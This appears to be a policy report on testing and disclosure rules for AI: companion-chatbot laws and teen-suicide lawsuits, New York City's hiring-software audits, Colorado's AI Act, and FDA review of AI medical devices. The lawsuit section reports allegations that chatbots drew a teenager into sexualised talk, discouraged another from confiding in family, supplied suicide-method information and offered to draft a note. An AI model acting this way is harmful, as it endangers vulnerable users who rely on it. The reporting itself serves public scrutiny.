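Consent assumes that a person can judge a risk and is free to refuse it. A thirteen-year-old may understand that a chatbot is software without understanding how months of intimate conversation with it could affect them. Someone who turns to a chatbot in despair at three in the morning, because nobody else is awake, has little alternative, and despair affects judgement. Users also agree only once, at sign-up, before they grow attached to the chatbot, and a child's parents may not have agreed at all.

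Two deaths have shaped the debate. One was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a television character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that they had designed an addictive product that drew her son into sexualised conversations and failed to respond properly when he wrote about suicide. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up.

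In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms they did not publish. The settlement let the companies avoid a trial over whether the product was defective.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that no one stopped the conversations, and that the company cut safety testing short to release the model before a competitor's.

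In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent. In citing its terms, OpenAI treated them as if a teenager had read and weighed them, which few adults do. If OpenAI's count is right, Adam died even though he had received more than 100 referrals similar to those SB 243 requires.

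Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November, four of them over suicides. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued the company in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, saying its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children before and after release, how they earned money from engagement, and how they designed and approved characters. It also asked how they enforced age limits, what they told users and parents, and what they did with the conversations. The commission can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies' answers are also a form of disclosure, made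 to officials who can compare them and open a case.

### Laws that go beyond notice

The California Legislature passed a stricter bill alongside SB 243. *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it could amount to a ban for all minors. His worry was reasonable, since no developer can prove that a chatbot will never produce a harmful sentence.

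On 10 September 2026 he signed a compromise named after Adam Raine. Under Adam's Law, the text of which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Most of the other duties begin on 1 July 2027. By default, a child may chat for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, without push notifications or, in most cases, a memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, among other things:

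- claiming to be human or conscious
- expressing romantic interest in the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging the child from taking breaks or talking to a suitable adult.

Adam's Law also requires a form of testing. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them, describe its methods and reduce the risks it finds. An outside auditor must examine the operator's compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that, and sooner if a planned modification increases the risk. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, though emotional harm counts only if it is serious.

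The standard is the weak point because the operator picks the tests, judges the results and decides what counts as a reasonable remedy. No authority has to approve the chatbot before release. The operator also chooses and pays the auditor, although the fee must not depend on the result. The attorney general receives a summary and needs a reason to ask for the full report. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032, and this probably includes the makers of most specialist companion apps.

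Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacements take effect.

A New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 bans a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, starting on 1 January 2027. They include pretending to be human and, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), building emotional dependency. Violations can cost up to $25,000, and Levy reports that a court could also shut the chatbot down.

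Enforcing such a ban will probably also require testing. The state could have testers pose as a lonely thirteen-year-old in a thousand conversations and count how often the chatbot tries to keep the child from leaving. Some conversations would have to be very long, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

### Objections

American companies have a constitutional right to free speech, but courts readily let states require a plain factual notice. They are more suspicious of rules about what a product may express. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and courts could also strike down a ban on chatbots that flatter minors. Supporters reply that these laws regulate product design. The judge in the Garcia case declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output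 as protected speech, which gave them some encouragement. The federal government may also challenge these laws. The law firm Nelson Mullins describes a presidential order that set up a task force to contest state AI laws, partly on free speech grounds.

To identify children, an operator must check every user's age, including that of adults who confide in a chatbot because it is anonymous. Eichen and Leong report that California's draft rules for online age checks reject a user's own declaration but accept facial analysis or government identification. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age.

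Legislators have tried to limit the loss of privacy from age checks. In California, a phone can pass an app the user's age bracket without a name or document. LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York requires at least one method that needs no government ID and makes companies delete the data after the check. These measures address much of the privacy objection for apps but less of it for websites, where no phone setting supplies the user's age bracket.

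A third worry is that restrictions will take support away from lonely people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports this benefit, and one of its experiments measured loneliness before and after a 15-minute chat. Over longer periods the benefit is less certain. A 21-day trial with 183 people, which *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also cites, found no overall effect on loneliness compared with playing word games, which were more habit-forming.

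Averages can hide people for whom a companion chatbot matters a great deal. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found emotional attachment in 4,432 posts by Character.AI users, about a fifth of the posts it examined. One user wrote that the chatbot "got me through a really dark time", and others grieved when a bot disappeared. People who post about their chatbot are probably more attached than most users, but they are also the ones a sudden restriction would hurt.

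Time limits are less restrictive than a ban, and the new laws don't restrict most adults. The hardest case is a teenager whose problem is at home. Adam's Law lets a chatbot give children information about abuse. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the operator can offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead of alerting a linked parent. It also need not alert the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. But the operator may have only the conversation to help it judge whether the parent is a danger to the child.

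## New York City's published audits of hiring software

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023, years before California's audits of companion chatbots begin. The city's Local Law 144 combines testing with disclosure. An auditor must test the software for bias, but an employer can keep using the software no matter how badly it performs. The main consequence of a bad result is that the employer must publish it.

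The law covers software that scores, ranks or recommends people for a job or a promotion, such as a program that reads CVs and suggests whom to interview. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and the rules that implement it give employers who use hiring software three duties. The first is to have an independent auditor conduct a bias audit no more than a year before any use of the software. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the software, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor other than the audit fee.

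Second, before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown.

Third, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and list the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer need not offer one. A candidate who objects to the software may therefore have to apply elsewhere.

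The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### A ratio without a pass mark

If a tool selects which applicants advance, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number who advance divided by the number who applied. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get its impact ratio.

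| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Women | 80 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The auditor makes the same comparison between racial and ethnic groups, and between combinations such as Hispanic women and Black men. The law sets no minimum for any of these ratios. In one of the city's examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and the rules would let the employer keep using it.

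An older federal guideline, the four-fifths rule, does set a threshold. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rule, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The women's ratio of 0.75 is below 0.80, so the tool would deserve a closer look. But this is only a rule of thumb, and it is unreliable for small groups. If two more women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.81. Even if the tool treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

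Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss the disparity that matters most to applicants. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but nearly everyone in the top 5 percent is a man. The impact ratio would be 1.00, which indicates no disparity, but an employer that interviews only the top 5 percent would interview hardly any women.

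### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023. The students checked 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. Only 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

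These numbers probably understate compliance somewhat because the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers email to applicants. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and other employers may behave differently.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to publish anything. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same program and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to explain its decision. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

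An employer that has posted no audit may be breaking the law, may have lawfully concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may not use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". Because of this, an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination suit can cost much more than the city's fines. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the auditing industry. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that some thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. In the audits that the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. One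 would expect so few if employers were hiding bad results, but the figure does not prove that they were.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the software altogether because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. It is unclear whether applicants gained from this, because the people who read CVs instead may also be biased, and no law requires employers to measure or publish that bias.

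### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and several of her co-authors work for or with universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group. They gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list and some employers replace last year's audit with the new one.

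In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the nine in 386, because an audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is low. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

Gerchick and colleagues doubt that the audits show much about how employers use the tools. The rules allow auditors to use artificial "test data" if there are too few records of real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports did so. Some auditors filled in the scores with a random number generator, which provides no information about the software. Other auditors pooled records from several employers without reporting how many came from the employer that posted the audit. Employers choose their own cut-off scores, so a tool that looks fair in the pooled data may produce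 unequal results at one company.

The most common problem is that applicants often don't state their sex or race. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for at least some people, and the auditors left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect a group's selection rate. If *a* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them advanced, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*), assuming all the unknown applicants belong to that group.

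In the example above, suppose that 20 more people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 24/100 and the impact ratio 0.60. If they were all women and all advanced, the rate would be 44/100 and the ratio 1.10, so the tool would appear to favour women.

For the real audits, this method puts the lower bound below 0.8 for 70 percent of the impact ratios. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants instead resemble the known ones in sex and race, the share falls to 28 percent. Either way, an auditor should be cautious about calling a tool fair, but one auditor announced that tools had "passed" although it lacked sex and race data for the vast majority of applicants.

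### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mostly by responding to complaints. Few people are in a position to complain, because rejected applicants seldom know whether software played a part in the decision, let alone whether the employer gave it more weight than any other factor.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". His staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told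 one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped. All 32 companies had published something, so checking them could not have identified employers that had published nothing.

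The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised, for example, to route complaints properly, seek technical advice and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

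The refusal to look for violations is the most serious of these. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt, who report the city's reply, work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and would profit from stricter enforcement. Meanwhile, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

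### Colorado's duty of care, and its repeal

Colorado planned to go further than New York. Its AI Act of 2024 covered "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. European law also classes hiring systems as high-risk. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that developers and deployers would have had a duty of reasonable care. The Act also required annual impact assessments, programmes to manage risk, and reports of algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general. An employer that found a ratio of 0.75 would have had to show that it was taking reasonable care to protect applicants, and could not safely have just published the ratio and carried on.

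The Act never took effect. The legislature postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement on 14 May, after critics argued that the original would stifle innovation.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, when the formal repeal of the old text also takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law further.

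The remaining requirements are mostly disclosure, with some redress. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's known limitations and the kinds of data they trained it on. Employers must tell applicants that they use such a tool and, if they reject someone, explain in plain language within 30 days what part it played. The applicant can then correct wrong facts and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the software's answer.

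Suppose the software in the earlier example rejects a woman. In New York she may be able to look up the ratio of 0.75, but Local Law 144 does not entitle her to a reason for her rejection or another look at her application. Under Colorado's new law she will get an explanation and perhaps a review, but the law does not require anyone to check whether the tool favours men.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a company will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before facing action. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of a full-time job. The attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 and has until 1 January 2027 to adopt final ones. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the draft specifies who is qualified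 to conduct a review and what records employers must keep.

### Suing over a rejection

Neither New York's law nor Colorado's new one lets applicants sue over a breach of its rules, but both leave ordinary discrimination law in place. *Mobley v. Workday* is testing how far discrimination law reaches. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, a maker of personnel software, in February 2023. *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025) reports that he had sent more than 100 applications to companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected every time.

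Mobley first had to show that he could sue Workday, since it was not the employer. The federal court in California rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because it was plausible that they had delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. This matters because most employers lease their software and the vendor is usually the one that can change the model, but Local Law 144 puts its duties on the employer alone.

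In May 2025 the court let Mobley's age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) stresses that he only had to meet a lenient standard at this stage. The court has not found that the software discriminates.

Part of the dispute is whether job applicants can bring a "disparate impact" claim. The plaintiff in such a claim must show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, but need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had accepted that reading, but the California district court had rejected it in 2017.

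An applicant who wins an age claim can get lost pay, doubled if the violation was wilful, or a court order to be hired. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records that no published audit contains. Local Law 144 would have done little to help Mobley with his age claim, because the audits it requires cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability.

Litigation takes time. In June 2026, more than three years after Mobley sued, the judge was still deciding which claims could proceed. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that she allowed some claims under California law but excluded those of out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs.

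## Medical AI at the US Food and Drug Administration

A company must usually get permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling software that finds tumours on scans, because the law treats such software as a medical device. Employers need no such permission to start using hiring software. The FDA authorised its first AI device in 1995, so it has one of the longest records of testing AI before release.

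Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Programs that schedule appointments or store patient records are not devices, even when hospitals use them.

### Three routes to market

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I (low-risk) devices can go on sale without a review. Nearly all AI devices are in Class II (moderate risk), and Class III is for the highest-risk devices. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 authorised AI devices as of September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. The 1,614 devices reached the market by three routes.

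| Route | Used for | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from trials | 21 |

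The 510(k) route accounts for 96 percent of the total. The maker picks an older device, called the predicate, and compares its own device with it on intended use, technology and performance. A company with software that detects bleeding in the brain might run it on several hundred stored scans, check the results against radiologists' readings, and show that it does about as well as the predicate. The company does not have to try the software on new patients.

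The value of this comparison depends on how well the predicate was tested. If nobody tested the predicate on patients, a new device can be cleared without such testing and then serve as a predicate for later devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that a third of the AI devices cleared by this route descend from devices that did not use AI. The rules also allow a maker to cite a predicate that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

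A De Novo application has no predicate to cite, so the maker has to supply more evidence. Once the FDA grants the application, competitors can cite the new device as a predicate and use the 510(k) route.

### How much evidence the devices have

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 55.9 percent of the devices, stated that there was no such study for 24.1 percent, and did not mention whether there was one for the rest.

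Most studies with a known design were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the software on old records. Only 41 were non-randomised prospective studies, which follow new patients, and 12 were randomised trials. These last two groups cover about 6 percent of all the devices. About half of the summaries that reported a study did not give its design, so the true share may be higher.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 of the 1,357 devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 to a trial on a public register. Of those trials, 30 were prospective. Only three of the trials had a main measure that mattered directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured accuracy. The researchers relied on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they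 would have missed any trial that a summary left out.

Some devices don't need a trial that counts deaths. If a program measures the volume of a heart chamber, a cardiologist can check it against careful measurements by hand. A program that prioritizes scans for a radiologist is harder to judge from old records, because its benefit depends on how the radiologist responds to its advice. Busy staff may ignore it, or trust it so much that they stop checking the scans properly.

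Public device summaries also rarely describe who was tested. Lin and colleagues found that only 31 of 691 described the participants' demographic characteristics. The FDA can refuse a device, which New York City cannot do with hiring software, but patients and doctors often cannot find out whether a device works equally well for women and men.

### Approving updates in advance

Device law is designed for products that stay roughly the same after review. A significant change normally requires a new application, which suits a hip implant better than software that its developer wants to retrain every few months. Congress therefore wrote the "predetermined change control plan" into law in 2022. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices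 in August 2025.

In an example with invented figures, the maker of the software that detects bleeding in the brain expects hospitals to buy new scanners and wants to retrain the software on images from them. The plan sets aside 1,000 scans for testing, 400 with bleeding and 600 without, which the developers may never use for training. An updated version must find at least 368 of the 400 bleeds (92 percent) and raise no more than 60 false alarms.

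The first update finds 376 bleeds with 54 false alarms. The maker can release it without a new application, but must keep records and tell hospitals what has changed. The second update finds 380 bleeds but raises 75 false alarms, so the maker may not release it under the plan. Later the maker wants the software to detect tumours as well, which needs a new application however well the software performs, because it is a new use outside the plan.

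A version that finds only 90 percent of bleeds would reach 368 on this test by luck about one time in ten. A maker that kept trying new versions on the same 1,000 scans could eventually pass with a worse one, so a good plan would limit the attempts or require fresh scans. The maker also runs the tests itself, and the FDA relies on the maker's records unless it inspects them.

### What happens after sale

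Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and doctors may report them voluntarily. Lin and colleagues found 489 such reports about AI devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The reports concerned 36 devices. The other 655 devices had no reports, which could mean that they worked well or that problems went unnoticed.

These reports are suited to sudden failures, such as a program that attaches a scan to the wrong patient, but they are poor at detecting a gradual loss of accuracy, because there is no single event to report. Suppose a hospital changes its scanners and the software's detection rate falls from 92 to 85 percent. If the hospital sees ten brain bleeds a month, the software will miss less than one more each month. The radiologist may spot that bleed anyway, and if not, the miss will look like the radiologist's mistake.

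Regularly comparing the software's results with confirmed diagnoses could reveal the decline. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public advice on how to measure AI devices' performance in use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor these devices.

If a device turns out to be faulty, its maker may recall it, either by taking it off the market or by correcting it, for example with a software patch. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43.4 percent came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by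 the 510(k) route.

The recalls cluster early partly because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues also estimated how long devices go without a recall, using a method that accounts for this. About 3.4 percent of devices had a first recall in their first year, and roughly another 3 percent did over the next two years combined. The risk is therefore highest just after the review, when testing should ideally have already caught the worst faults.

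Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied. Makers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. But recalls were also more common among devices that combined software with hardware (12.1 percent) than among software sold alone (2.1 percent). After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, their estimates were too uncertain to show how much a missing study adds to the risk of a recall.

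A recall may also have nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for weak batteries, a cracked probe handle and lubricating grease that left marks on images. About three-quarters of the recalls they examined involved software, but the problem was often an ordinary bug.

The FDA does not compensate injured patients, so they have to sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Clearance through the 510(k) route, which most AI devices take, generally does not block these claims. But a patient first has to learn that software contributed to the mistake, and there may be no duty to tell them.

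### A hospital tool without FDA review

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, which the FDA had not reviewed.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They applied the model to the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. Its "area under the curve" was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

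The model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 percent of all stays, according to *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). By those figures, about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers conceded in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used a clinical definition that they considered more meaningful to patients. A regulator would have had to choose one of these methods before testing the model, and that choice could have determined whether the model passed.

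Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version outperformed the original at every site, with areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. But in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

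The new version also performed differently from hospital to hospital. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients. Even with the alarm set at 14, only 13 percent of the patients flagged in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26 percent at the Oregon site. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients, and a single national approval would not have removed the need for those tests.

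### What the FDA chose not to review in 2026

Congress decided in 2016 that "decision support" software for doctors is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work from medical information, give recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional check the reasons behind them.

The last condition replaces the regulator's test with disclosure to an expert. A doctor is much better able to use an explanation than someone scrolling through a privacy policy. Disclosure works less well if the doctor has two minutes to decide, or if the software is so often right that checking it seems pointless.

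In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these conditions. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation, or a patient's risk score for a particular disease, was a device. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency will not enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example of such software is a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The program remains subject to review if it predicts these events for the next 24 hours. Software that warns of sepsis a few hours ahead would seem to remain subject to review as well.

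A second document issued in January covers "general wellness" products. A wristband can now estimate blood pressure without FDA review if its maker presents the reading as information about fitness or sleep, makes no medical claims, and validates any values that look like clinical ones. The wristband may suggest seeing a doctor but may not tell the wearer that a reading is abnormal. The FDA had earlier warned WHOOP, a maker of wearables, that measuring blood pressure was inherently medical.

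FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency made them without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, think the agency had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) plays down the change because most of the old policy remains. The FDA could also resume enforcing the rules, since it declined to say that the newly tolerated software falls outside the law.

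### Chatbots that give health advice

No authorised device used generative AI as of September 2026, according to Mesko. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer health questions, but none has gone through device review. The exemption for decision support does not cover them when they advise patients, because it applies only to software for professionals. They remain outside device review mainly because their makers do not offer them as medical products. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

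A disclaimer of this kind does not settle the legal question, since the FDA can also consider how a company promotes its product. But Covington points out that the January guidance contains no policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers. Oddly, this means a small company that markets a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs authorisation, while a general chatbot can discuss depression with millions of people without it.

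The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. The agency asked members to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, and then variations such as offering it without a prescription or to children. The committee can only advise, and the meeting created no new duties. State laws on companion chatbots therefore cover some conversations about suicide that the FDA does not review.

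A first authorisation may be coming. In March 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to RecoveryAI's generative AI application for patients. The designation gives the company more help from the agency and a faster review, but does not allow it to sell the application.

### An FDA for AI

Some scholars would extend this kind of review to AI in general. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed an agency that would sort algorithms by risk, set performance standards, and require approval before release for the most dangerous ones. Tutt argued that lawsuits alone would not be enough, because the harm from a complex algorithm can be hard to predict and hard to trace to anyone's fault.

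In 2024, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, examined drug approval as a model for regulating AI. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe and that it works, while most AI companies can release a product and wait for someone else to find the harm, often a journalist or a whistleblower with far fewer resources than the company. Moving the burden of proof to the maker would work for AI as well as for drugs. A company that expects to need approval for its next product would also have good reason not to mislead the agency about its current one.

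The FDA's way of building knowledge also transfers to AI regulation. Before a drug trial starts, the FDA and the company agree on "end points", the results that will count as success. Over decades, the agency has learned from the whole industry's failures and successes. The AI Now Institute would like a regulator to build similar expertise about AI. The record on AI devices suggests that this will not happen by itself, because the public still cannot learn how makers tested many of them.

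Other features of drug regulation fit AI poorly. A drug trial tests a product for a stated disease, and software that detects brain bleeds has an equally clear purpose. But a frontier model may be used for anything from writing code to discussing chest pain, and the AI Now Institute accepts that nobody can establish whether such a system is safe and effective in general. It sees more promise in reviewing particular applications and requiring documentation of the underlying model. A regulator could also test a model for specific dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, without knowing all its other uses.

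A drug also stays the same molecule after approval, whereas developers constantly revise their models. Change control plans partly solve this problem for medical software because the maker can say in advance what will change and which test will detect a mistake, but frontier model developers often cannot predict what the next version will be able to do.

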